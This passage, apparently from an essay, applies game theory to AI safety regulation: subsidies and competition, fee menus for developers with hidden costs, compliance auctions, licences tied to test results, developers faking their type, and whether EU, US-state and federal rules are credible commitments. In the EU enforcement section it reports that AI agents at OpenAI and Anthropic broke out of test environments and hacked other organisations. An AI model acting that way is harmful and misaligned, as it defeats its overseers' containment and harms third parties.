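The government has three policy options. It can sharpen price competition, which raises θp, for instance by banning hidden fees. It can sharpen quality competition, which raises θq, by punishing false claims like those of DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". Or it can pay part of the provider's computing costs, as several Chinese cities do.

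The table puts numbers into the formulas to show how much the results depend on costs. *c*F and *c*V are both 1 when costs are high and 0.26 when they are low. Before any policy, θp, θq and the general model's own quality are all zero. Stronger price competition raises θp to 1, and stronger quality competition raises θq to 0.5. Consumer benefit is net of government spending on the subsidy.

| Costs | Policy | Quality | Price | Consumer benefit | Each firm's profit | Provider's profit |
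|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | None | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.300 |
| High | Price competition | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.147 | 0.063 | 0.383 |
| High | Quality competition | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.114 | 0.063 | 0.338 |
| High | 30% subsidy | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.307 |
| Low | None | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.485 | 0.070 | 0.696 |
| Low | Price competition | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.449 | 0.102 | 0.670 |
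| Low | 30% subsidy | 1.24 | 1.37 | 0.516 | 0.078 | 0.869 |

Price competition reduces what a firm earns on each sale, so the firm gains less from attracting customers with a better product and buys less fine-tuning. When fine-tuning is expensive, firms buy little of it anyway, so quality hardly falls and customers benefit from the lower price. When fine-tuning is cheap, quality falls much more, and customers lose more from the worse product than they gain from the lower price. The firms earn more in that case, partly because they save on fine-tuning.

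A subsidy, by contrast, works better when costs are low. It always improves the product, but at high costs firms respond so weakly that the government spends almost twice what consumers gain. At low costs they respond strongly enough for a 30 percent subsidy to pay for itself, though a larger one may not. In the low-cost example, a 50 percent subsidy would cost the government 0.722 and bring consumers 0.689. Beijing covers up to 30 percent of computing costs and Shenzhen up to 50 percent.

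Qian and colleagues prove that competition on quality helps consumers whenever the model has an equilibrium, because each firm improves its product to win customers from the other. In every such case the firms lose profit, while the provider gains by selling more fine-tuning. At the low costs in the table, raising θq to 0.5 would make each firm want unlimited fine-tuning, so there would be no equilibrium, and the table omits that case.

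The effects of the two kinds of cost depend on the sum *c*F + 2*c*V. In the example, the increase in price competition helps consumers only if this sum is above 0.82, and a small subsidy pays for itself only if the sum is below 1. Parts of the paper's policy discussion reverse these conditions, contradicting both its formal results and the table. For instance, the discussion recommends subsidies in healthcare because healthcare data are expensive to prepare.

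Qian and colleagues expect that as computing gets cheaper, subsidies will become worthwhile and price competition will become harmful. That may take longer than one would expect from falling chip prices alone, because their calculation counts data preparation twice and much of that work is skilled labour. Thomson Reuters, for example, reportedly spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions.

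The conclusion about subsidies also depends on leaving out profits. At high costs, the 30 percent subsidy leaves consumers and the government worse off by a combined 0.004, but the firms and the provider gain 0.011. A regulator that used the running example's measure of welfare, which includes profit, would favour the subsidy at both cost levels. As in the model of safety floors, the policies come from outside the game. A government can't choose θp itself, only policies such as a ban on hidden fees, and nobody knows how far such a ban would raise θp.

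### If specialists could choose among providers

Both models have a single upstream firm, though the medical software company could choose between GPT and Claude. Competition among generalists would make it much harder for any of them to skip safety work. Under a floor of 0.49, a specialist earns 0.005 with a general model that has had no safety work. If a rival generalist offered a safety level of 0.25 on the same terms, the specialist would earn 0.1875, so it would switch, and the rival would also earn 0.1875. If the generalists kept outbidding each other on safety until neither made a profit, they would provide a level of 0.68 and the finished product would reach 0.93, far above the floor.

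That outcome requires the specialist to see how safe each model is before it chooses, and to be able to switch easily. A specialist that has spent months adapting one model may be stuck with it. Generalists would also be less willing to bid, because one that pays for safety work and then loses the customer can't recover the money. Laufer and colleagues leave the case of several generalists open, but suggest that each might concentrate on some industries and leave others to competitors.

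Some developers give their models away. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model, according to Fast Company Middle East. If such a developer takes no share of a specialist's revenue, then in the game-theoretic model it does no safety work for that specialist, with or without a rule. A floor on the specialist then can't backfire, but the specialist has to do all the safety work itself.

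Competition among specialists might also change the result. According to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Xu and colleagues adapted an earlier, regulation-free version of the model to specialists that compete and enter the market over time. They found that making models more open can backfire too.

In the pricing model, competition among providers would matter more than any of the three policies. If it forced them to charge each firm only the cost of its fine-tuning and nothing for inference, which the pricing model assumes is free to provide, consumer benefit in the low-cost example would rise from 0.485 to 0.927. Sharper price competition between the two firms would then raise consumer benefit further, to 1.026, whereas it lowered consumer benefit when there was a single provider. However, no provider could recover the cost of training a general model at those prices,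 so in practice prices would have to stay well above that level.

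## When the regulator does not know the developer's costs or risks

Every rule so far has relied on figures that a regulator would have to get mostly from the firms. If the regulator asks a developer how much its safeguards cost, the developer has a reason to exaggerate, because a higher cost justifies a laxer floor. Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, usually for utilities such as electricity and telephone companies. Their main answer is to let the firm choose from several rules and to make the laxer ones more expensive.

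### A menu of two floors

Suppose the developer in the running example is one of two *types*. Safeguards cost a low-cost developer 0.1*s*² and a high-cost developer 0.4*s*², perhaps because the low-cost developer already has good records of attempted fraud. The developer knows its type, and the regulator thinks the two are equally likely. Either type charges 0.60, sells 0.4 units and earns 0.16 before paying for safeguards.

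If the regulator knew the developer's type, it would set a floor of 1 for a low-cost developer, giving welfare of 0.14, and a floor of 0.25 for a high-cost one, giving welfare of 0.065. Average welfare would be 0.1025. But a low-cost developer earns only 0.06 under a floor of 1. If it posed as high-cost and got the floor of 0.25, it would earn 0.154, which is 0.094 more.

The regulator could ignore what the developer says and set one floor for both types. A floor of 1 would cost a high-cost developer 0.4, so it would withdraw. The best single floor is 0.4, which is too lax for the low-cost type and too strict for the high-cost type.

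The regulator can do better by *screening*, which means offering a menu designed so that each type of developer picks the option meant for it. Here the options are a floor of 1 with no fee and a floor of 0.25 with a fee of 0.094. The fee cancels what a low-cost developer would gain from the lower floor, so it accepts the floor of 1. A high-cost developer would lose 0.24 under that floor, so it chooses the lower one, pays the fee and keeps 0.041. The fee only moves money from the developer to the government, so expected welfare is as high as if the regulator had known the developer's type.

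| Rule | Low-cost developer's floor | High-cost developer's floor | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator believes what the developer says | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0744 |
| Floor of 1 for both | 1 | withdraws | 0.0700 |
| Floor of 0.4 for both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0800 |
| Menu with a fee of 0.094 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1025 |

### When the regulator cares less about profit

The menu works this well because a dollar of profit counts the same as any other dollar in the running example. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, let the regulator care more about consumers than about the firm. Their regulator never sees the firm's costs, so it asks the firm to report them and sets a price and a subsidy based on the report.

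*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) gives a version with two types of firm. Suppose, for example, that a unit costs either 0.2 or 0.3 to supply, with equal probability, and that the regulator values profit half as much as consumer benefit. The regulator sets a price of 0.20 for a firm that reports the low cost and 0.35 for one that reports the high cost. At 0.35, the high-cost firm sells 0.65 units instead of the 0.70 it would sell at cost. A low-cost firm that claimed to have the high cost would save 0.1 on each of those units, so the regulator has to leave it a profit of 0.065 to make it report its cost truthfully. That profit would be 0.070 if the high-cost firm sold at cost. The regulator thus accepts an inefficient price for the high-cost firm in order to leave the low-cost firm less profit.

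The same reasoning applies to safeguards. If the regulator in the running example gave profit half weight, it would raise the fees until a high-cost developer earned nothing and lower that developer's floor from 0.25 to 0.18. A low-cost developer's floor would stay at 1. The low-cost developer profits because it could meet the high-cost developer's floor more cheaply, and lowering that floor shrinks the advantage. This lets the regulator collect more from the low-cost developer, but a safety agency might find it hard to explain why it had relaxed another developer's standard to do so.

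Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, assume that the regulator can see what the firm spends, but not how hard it tried to save money. A large bill for filters could mean a difficult problem or careless engineering. The regulator can offer a choice between a fixed payment, which lets the firm keep whatever it saves, and a payment that covers part of any overrun. An efficient firm prefers the fixed payment. A less efficient firm takes the other, which gives it less reason to keep its costs down. In this model the regulator distorts costs instead of prices. An AI regulator with full access to a developer's accounts would still need to offer such a choice, because the accounts don't show how little the safeguards could have cost.

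Some hidden information does not hurt the regulator. Armstrong and Sappington describe firms whose fixed costs are high when their running costs are low. A firm that exaggerates its running costs therefore also understates its fixed costs, and if the two effects are of similar size, it gains nothing by lying. The same might be true of a developer that can either train a model to refuse, which has a high one-time cost, or filter every request. If it claims that its filters are expensive, it also implies that its training was cheap.

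### What breaks the menu

If the regulator cannot charge fees, every developer will pick the laxest floor on the menu, so the regulator might as well offer only one. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study Baron and Myerson's problem with all payments ruled out. They find conditions under which the best rule is a single price cap for every type of firm. In some cases, the best cap is low enough to drive the highest-cost firms out of the market.

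The running example has a similar turning point. If the regulator thinks the developer is equally likely to have low or high costs, it should set a floor of 0.4 and keep both types. If it thinks the chance of low costs is above about 62 percent, it should require full safeguards and accept that a high-cost developer would leave.

A delay is a poor substitute for a fee because it destroys value for the developer and its buyers, whereas a fee transfers money. To deter a low-cost developer from choosing the laxer floor, the regulator would have to make anyone who chose it wait through 59 percent of the time in which the model could be sold. Expected welfare would then be 0.076, less than with one floor for everybody.

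The fees are harder to set when there are more types of developer. Suppose a third developer has the original cost of 0.2*s*², for which the best floor is 0.5. The regulator has to charge 0.075 for that floor, to stop low-cost developers from choosing it, and 0.113 for the floor of 0.25. If costs can take any value between 0.1*s*² and 0.4*s*², the fee for a floor of 0.25 has to be 0.15 more than the fee for a floor of 1. A high-cost developer earns only 0.135 before the fee, so it would withdraw. To keep it, the government would have to pay every developer at least 0.015, including those that need it least.

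A better alternative elsewhere has the same effect. A high-cost developer earns 0.041 under the two-item menu, so it would leave if it could earn 0.05 abroad, and the public would lose the 0.065 of welfare from its product. The regulator could cut the fee to 0.085 and pay 0.009 to any developer that accepted the floor of 1. This would restore the full 0.1025, but only if the regulator can pay subsidies as well as collect fees.

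### When the two sides disagree about harm

With a continuous range of costs, the fee for a floor *f* can be 0.2(1 − *f*), which equals the harm that remains when the developer sells 0.4 units. The developer then pays for the harm it leaves and decides how much is worth preventing. The regulator no longer has to know the cost of safeguards, but it does have to know the harm. For a new model, it may have only a guess, and the developer's guess may be lower.

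Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer who is more optimistic than the rest of society. Neither side persuades the other without new evidence. The developer can release a model to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the model is. In a second period, the model can be released to everyone or withdrawn from the market.

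The textbook remedy is to make the developer pay for whatever harm occurs. A developer that shares the regulator's beliefs will then make the choices the regulator would have made, but a more optimistic one will expect to pay less and take too much risk. Suppose, in the running example without safeguards, that the regulator thinks harm is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.2 per unit, an average of 0.7. A developer that agreed would charge 0.95 and sell only 0.05 units. A developer that saw a 90 percent chance of the lower figure would expect to pay 0.3 per unit, charge 0.75 and sell 0.25 units. By the regulator's estimate, welfare would then be −0.006, which is worse than having no product.

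The regulator could charge its own estimate in advance, so that the developer's optimism about the bill would not matter. But an optimistic developer would still expect the test results to clear the model and lower the charge, so it would value the test more than the regulator did and run it on too many people. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the group's size, a developer that expects twice the benefit from the results wants a group four times as large. A tax could correct for this if the regulator knew what the developer believed. But the tax would be lower for pessimistic developers, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic.

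Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a rule with two stages:

1. The regulator approves the model for release or allows only a test, with a cap on the number of users.
2. After seeing the results, it approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, because every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the regulator's ideal one. The cap therefore holds all of them to the same size. With the harm figures above, releasing the AI model to everyone at a price of 0.60 gives an expected welfare of −0.04, and a ban gives 0. If a test revealed the true harm, the regulator would approve the AI model only when harm was 0.2, and expected welfare would be 0.08 in each later period. Testing on a tenth of the market for one period would lower expected welfare in that period by 0.004.

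The rule also works when a developer cannot be made to pay more than its revenue, a limit that weakens a tax on actual harm. The regulator does not have to commit to the second decision in advance, because after the test it does what is best. Britain's financial regulator has run a similar scheme for new financial products since 2015, and more than 50 others have adopted the approach.

I trust the case for testing more than the proof that the rule is optimal. The proof treats the regulator's beliefs as correct and assumes that no developer is more worried than the regulator. A cap cannot make a cautious developer test more than it wants to. Test results are also public in the theoretical model, whereas a company that runs its own test could withhold bad results. Gillis and colleagues consider letting an agency save money by examining an AI model only after something has gone wrong, but that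 would be too late to prevent the harm.

The result against taxes is also limited, since it covers only taxes that rise in proportion to sales. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer exceeding the cap would work just as well as the cap, but it would effectively be a cap itself.

### An auction for safer models

Approving every model that meets a fixed standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays their bid whether they win or lose. The bid is the money a developer spends on making its model compliant, which it cannot get back.

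1. The regulator announces a minimum standard and a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend and submits its model.
3. The regulator rejects models below the minimum and pairs the others at random.
4. Both models in a pair may go on sale, and the more compliant one also earns the premium.

Suppose that meeting the minimum costs 0.25, and that the developers who enter value the premium at anything from 0 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. In equilibrium, a developer that values it at 0.2 spends 0.29, compared with 0.25 under a minimum standard alone. It beats 40 percent of its rivals, so it expects to gain 0.08 from the premium for the extra 0.04 of spending.

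Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by up to 20 percent and participation by up to 15 percent, compared with a minimum standard alone. They calculate these gains from the equilibrium formulas under two assumed distributions of developers' valuations, one flat and one with most values near the middle. They also simulate 100,000 contests to check that a developer does worse if it bids up to 50 percent above or below the amount given by the formula. Neither calculation uses data on what real developers would pay for a tax credit or a faster review.

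The comparison also favors the auction because the premium is a reward that the minimum standard lacks. A flat subsidy to every developer that passed would attract more entrants too, but it would not make them exceed the minimum. The model assumes that a given level of compliance costs every developer the same and that developers differ only in how much they value a release and the premium. The auction therefore does not directly address the problem of a low-cost developer posing as a high-cost one.

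### Licences that depend on test results

The auction requires the regulator to measure compliance accurately. But the regulator may see only a model's answers to a limited number of test cases, while the provider knows much more. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when such a regulator can keep out every non-compliant provider without losing any compliant one.

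In one scheme, the regulator charges an entry fee and offers a menu of licences. Each licence lets the provider earn an amount that depends on its test results, up to a cap. The provider knows its own model and enters only if some licence would earn it more, on average, than the fee. In one experiment, the fee is 15 and the cap is 250. If a licence pays either the full cap or nothing, the fee deters a non-compliant provider only if its chance of passing is at most 6 percent, because 6 percent of 250 is 15.

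Singh and colleagues prove that a suitable menu exists if and only if the results that count as non-compliant form a closed, convex set. Closed means, roughly, that a model exactly on the borderline fails, and convex means that a random mixture of two failing models must also fail.

Many reasonable rules do not meet the first condition. Suppose a medical model must be more than 75 percent accurate for men and for women. Model A is 90 percent accurate for men and 70 percent for women, and model B is the reverse, so both fail. A provider that picks one of them at random for each patient averages 80 percent accuracy for each group, and passes without improving either model.

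No licence can solve this problem, because the mixture always earns, on average, halfway between what A and B earn. If the mixture can recover the fee, at least one of the failing models can too. The regulator therefore has to either let in a failing model or turn away a provider that meets the standard, possibly one whose single model is 80 percent accurate for everyone.

Checklists usually have the same defect, because a provider that fails any one item is non-compliant. The regulator can treat every mixture of failing models as a failure, but it then loses some compliant providers. It can instead set a minimum for the average across groups, which satisfies the condition. But a provider could then offset poor results for women with good results for men, which may be what the rule was meant to prevent.

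When the condition holds, the method can work with real models. Singh and colleagues tested it on two models that classify birds in photographs as waterbirds or landbirds. One had learned to rely on whether the background was water or land, and it never recovered its fee. The other had been trained to avoid that shortcut, and its licence rose to the cap. The guarantee depends on providers knowing how their models will score and caring only about average earnings. A small firm with a compliant model might still stay out because it could not afford to lose the fee.

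### Developers that act out a false type

A regulator that cannot trust a developer's claims about its costs might try to infer them from its actions, for instance by imposing floors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in turn. A high-cost developer would withdraw at 0.7, because the safeguards would cost it 0.196. To pass for high-cost, a low-cost developer would have to withdraw too, giving up a profit of 0.111 during that trial. It would also have to show four times its real safeguard costs in its accounts, which a good audit might catch. If the regulator then settled on a floor of 0.25 instead of 1, the developer would gain 0.094 in every later period, so it would recover the lost profit in little more than one period.

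Gan, Xu and colleagues analyse how a follower can gain by imitating another type in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019). In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas, and there are two equally likely types of poacher. One values the first area far more than the second, and the other values both the same. If each type behaves naturally, the ranger's average payoff is 0.25. But the first type raises its payoff from 0 to 1 by acting like the second, because the ranger then patrols the first area less. The ranger's average payoff falls to 0.

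The ranger can recover almost all of the loss by adjusting the patrols very slightly, so that a poacher of the second type attacks the second area. A poacher of the first type would then have to attack that area too in order to pass as the second type, and the area is worth too little to it. The ranger's average payoff is then 0.2475. The fee of 0.094 in the running example works in much the same way, by making the false identity unattractive to the developer that would use it.

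Gan and colleagues show that a leader who ignores deception can lose almost all of the payoff it could have had. Finding the best menu against deception is NP-hard, and so is approximating it. The problem becomes tractable if the leader can randomise and only considers menus under which each type of follower does best by being honest. Deception can also help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower that pretends to prefer cooperation persuades the leader to cooperate, and both end up better off.

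In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the follower can act as if it had any payoffs at all, not only those of a type the leader already has in mind. In one of the paper's examples, adapted to regulation, the regulator chooses a strictness *x* between 0 and 1, and gets *x* if the developer stays in the market and 0 if it leaves. The developer gets 1 − *x* if it stays and 0.1 if it leaves. A regulator that knew this would choose 0.9, leaving the developer with 0.1. If the developer always behaves as though leaving were worth 1, the regulator learns to choose 0, and the developer gets 1. The deception multiplies the developer's payoff by 10 here, and this multiple grows without limit as the developer's true payoff from leaving approaches 0.

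Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always compute its best false payoffs, or come as close as it likes, in polynomial time. The regulator has some protection, because it may notice the deception if the developer's responses don't fit a consistent set of payoffs. The developer also cannot push the regulator below the payoff the regulator could guarantee itself whatever the developer did. In the strictness example that guarantee is 0, because the developer can always leave. A government that could turn to another supplier would have a higher guarantee, so it would lose less to a developer that was only pretending it might leave.

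## Checking whether a rule is a credible commitment

The developer also has to judge the regulator. It builds safeguards in the running example because the model assumes that the regulator will keep its word. Four questions help to check whether a real regulator would:

1. Can the developer observe the rule before it acts?
2. Can the regulator detect a breach?
3. Who can change the rule, and how fast?
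4. Would the regulator still want to enforce the rule after a breach?

### Why a sensible regulator breaks its word

Even a well-informed regulator with good intentions can fail on the fourth question. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants no houses on a flood plain. If people believed that the government would never build dams, nobody would live there. But once the houses exist, the dams are worth their cost. People know this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, meaning that the best plan at the start is no longer the best choice later.

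Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if the government's choice in each period is the best one, given what people have already done and given that it will choose the same way in future. A government that follows a consistent policy does worse than one that can bind itself, because when it makes later choices, it ignores how people's expectations of those choices shaped their earlier decisions. This matters only if the expected policy changes those decisions and the decisions affect welfare. Both are true of AI safeguards. The developer chooses *s* = 0.5 if it expects enforcement and *s* = 0 if it doesn't, and welfare is 0.05 higher when it expects enforcement.

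The problem arises even when a government takes the whole future into account, because it cannot influence decisions that people have already made. Governments can sometimes resist the temptation to break a promise, as patents show. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it, but few people would cancel the patent, because that would discourage later inventors. The Money and Banking primer *Time Consistency* applies the idea to prudential regulation, the rules meant to keep banks sound. A government may promise never to rescue a bank, but the promise is hard to keep when a large one is about to fail.

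### Whether the developer can see the rule

In the model, the developer sees the rule clearly before it acts. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even a slight chance of misreading the leader's move can remove the whole advantage of moving first.

For example, suppose the regulator in the first section's inspection table decides whether to inspect, and the developer learns of the decision from a report that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the developer is certain that the regulator has chosen to inspect, it will dismiss a report of no inspection as an error and build the safeguards anyway. But then the regulator would gain by cancelling the inspection, just as if it had only promised one. If neither side randomizes, the only equilibrium is therefore no inspection and no safeguards.

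Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out random choices. With the same 1 percent error, the game in the table has another equilibrium, in which the regulator inspects 99 percent of the time. The developer always builds safeguards after a report of an inspection. After a report of no inspection, which is as likely to be wrong as right, it builds them about half the time. The regulator's average payoff is 1.99, almost the 2 it would get if the developer could see its choice perfectly.

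*Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality, and experienced players did not behave as he predicted. In Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024), the second player can pay for a more precise signal, and there is an equilibrium in which commitment keeps its full value. This is closer to how companies deal with statutes, since a developer can hire lawyers to read them. Small errors of interpretation are therefore unlikely to stop a published rule from working as a commitment. A secret rule is a more serious problem because the developer may be unable to find out what it requires, however much it spends.

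### An empty threat

In the running example, announcing a floor of 0.5 in advance does not help the regulator if the developer still presents a finished product with *s* = 0. Welfare is again 0.04 with the product and 0 without it, so the regulator waives the rule. A developer that expects this will skip the safeguards and earn 0.16 instead of 0.11.

The regulator's threat to block an unsafe product is not credible if the product is better than no product. In the running example, consumer benefit and profit add up to 0.24 and the developer sells 0.4 units, so blocking is the better choice only if harm exceeds 0.6 per unit. Harm is 0.5 per unit, so the threat is not credible.

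This assumes that nobody can add safeguards later. If the developer can, the regulator may do better to keep the product off the market until the safeguards are in place. Adding them costs 0.05 and takes up some of the time the developer could spend selling the product. The regulator gains by requiring the safeguards first if adding them takes less than about 36 percent of that time.

The calculation also assumes that buyers have no alternative. If a rival sells an equally good product at the same price with safeguards of 0.5, a block would move buyers to the rival and halve the harm from each unit. So a threat to block is least believable when the product has no substitute and nobody can fix it.

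A fine avoids the problem because the product stays on sale. In the running example, the regulator loses nothing by collecting the fine. But skipping the safeguards saves the developer 0.05, which is 21 percent of its revenue, so a fine must be at least that large to deter this, even if it is sure to be imposed.

### Two ways to make the threat believable

The developer does not have to be sure that the regulator will act in order to comply. If it believes it will be blocked with probability *b*, it earns 0.16(1 − *b*) on average by ignoring the rule and 0.11 by complying, so it complies if *b* is at least 31 percent. That belief may be reasonable if the developer does not know how officials assess the harm. Officials who put the harm at 0.7 per unit would want to block the product, so a one-in-three chance of facing such officials is enough.

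For a block to happen, the rule must still be in force, the regulator must notice the breach, and it must then act. Suppose the developer puts these chances at 80, 70 and 50 percent. Each is at least even, but the chance of all three is only 28 percent, so the developer skips the safeguards.

A legislature can make action more likely by choosing an enforcer who considers only harm, since that official would block any unsafe product. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff similarly proposed appointing a central bank governor who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the running example, though, an official who considers only harm would prefer no product at all, so the legislature would have to set the floor itself.

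The regulator can also protect its reputation. Suppose one such case comes up every year. If the regulator blocks the first developer that breaks the rule, all later developers comply, and welfare is 0.09 a year. If it waives the rule once, nobody believes it again, and welfare is 0.04 a year. Let the *discount factor* δ be the value today of one unit of welfare next year. The two choices are then worth:

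- block: 0 now and 0.09 in every later year, or 0.09δ/(1 − δ) in total
- waive: 0.04 now and in every later year, or 0.04/(1 − δ) in total

Blocking is at least as good if 0.09δ ≥ 0.04, so δ must be at least 0.44.

Most governments value next year more than that, but the discount factor must also account for the chance that the rule will be repealed. A regulator that discounts next year's welfare by 5 percent will block the product only if it thinks the chance of repeal before the next case is below 53 percent.

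Enforcement is harder to justify when the product is valuable even without safeguards. If each unit caused only 0.3 of harm, the best floor would be 0.3. Welfare would be 0.138 with that floor and 0.12 with no safeguards. The regulator would need a discount factor of at least 0.87 for enforcing the floor to be worthwhile, and a 9 percent yearly chance of repeal would be enough for it to choose not to enforce it.

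Reputation makes a rule credible only if later developers can see what happened to the first one, which a confidential settlement would prevent. It also fails if everyone knows which case will be the last. The regulator would waive the rule in the last case, so it would have no reputation to protect in the one before, and so on back to the first. An official about to leave office similarly has little reason to protect a reputation for enforcement.

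### Compute thresholds in the European Union

The table gives the legal basis of the main rules as of December 2026. Courts can also strike down rules or limit their reach.

| Rule | Legal source | Highest penalty | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model | European Parliament and Council; the Commission can adjust the threshold |
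| California's frontier model law | SB 53, a state statute | $1 million per violation | State legislature; Congress can override it |
| US review before release | Executive Order 14409 | None | The president |
| US export licences | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | $1 million and 20 years in prison for a wilful violation | Commerce Department; Congress |
| China's registration of generative AI services | Interim Measures of 2023 | Suspension of the service | The cyberspace regulator and six other agencies |

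The EU threshold is easy to observe. The AI Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer can estimate that figure before training starts. In its Q&A on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But nothing in the Act corresponds to a floor of 0.5, so the developer can't see how much safety will satisfy the regulator.

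It is easier to detect that a developer has crossed the threshold than that it has neglected its duties. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. But Tech Policy Press points out that computation is only a screen for risk, because later fine-tuning can change a model's capabilities using little extra computation. To check the duties themselves, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. Under *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu), a developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or denies access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the other rules.

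The Act is fairly hard to change. The Commission has to propose an amendment, and Parliament and the Council have to agree to it, as they did in 2026 when they postponed other parts of the Act. But the Commission can change the compute threshold on its own, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Whether the Commission would enforce the rules is less certain, since it has had the power to do so only since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first case in October, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' answers in early December, and that Bloomberg expected formal proceedings that month or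 in January. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during tests, but the Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

The fine may also be too small. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps it at 3 percent of the preceding year's global turnover. In the running example, 3 percent of revenue is 0.0072, which could enforce a floor of at most 0.19, even if the regulator caught every breach. For a developer whose revenue doubles every year, the cap is only 1.5 percent of current revenue.

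A fine of 3 percent of revenue may be enough to make a large developer run tests and file reports, which probably cost it far less. To enforce more expensive safeguards, the Commission might have to restrict or recall the model, which would hurt European businesses that rely on it. The EU rule is therefore a credible commitment to fine a developer that fails to test or report, but not yet to take a leading model off the market.

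### Compute thresholds in US states

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

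A developer can easily observe these duties, but it writes the safety framework itself. The state enforces the developer's promises but sets no minimum standard for them. If buyers placed no value on safeguards, as in the running example, the developer would promise as little as the law allowed.

The states also depend heavily on developers' own reports, although SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Audits should make breaches easier to detect, but the fines are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe the main duties. A fine that small can make a developer publish a document, but not build costly safeguards. The threat to fine is still easy to believe, because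 an attorney general can sue over a missing report without depriving anyone of a useful product.

Congress is the main threat to these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed a pause in 2027 that covered the Illinois law, the audits could not begin on time. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

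The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but his administration can challenge one in court. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The state rules are therefore credible in the near future for duties that cost little to meet, but a developer deciding what to build for 2028 has good reason to doubt that they will still apply.

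### Release rules in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order contains no penalty for refusing, and section 3(c) rules out using that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing.

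The president could not have gone much further by executive order. According to Just Security, a mandatory scheme would need either an existing statutory power, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. A president can also revoke the order with a signature. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required testing and reporting, in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters.

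Developers also have trouble observing the rule. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), officials share the threshold only "as appropriate". They finalised the framework in August but had still not published it on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies worried that firms without a briefing would stay out of the framework because they knew too little about it.

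A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. For a company with good contacts in Washington, a private answer may be as useful as a published rule. But other developers cannot learn from that answer what the government will require of them.

By itself, then, the order is a request, not a commitment. In the running example, a developer that saw no chance of punishment would ignore any request that cost it money. OpenAI nevertheless limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and the government approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* attributes OpenAI's compliance to the Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models, which had led Anthropic to withdraw them two weeks earlier. The think tank is a strong critic of the administration, and OpenAI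 may have had other reasons to agree. But the think tank's explanation fits the model, because a developer will obey a voluntary rule if it fears punishment under another law.

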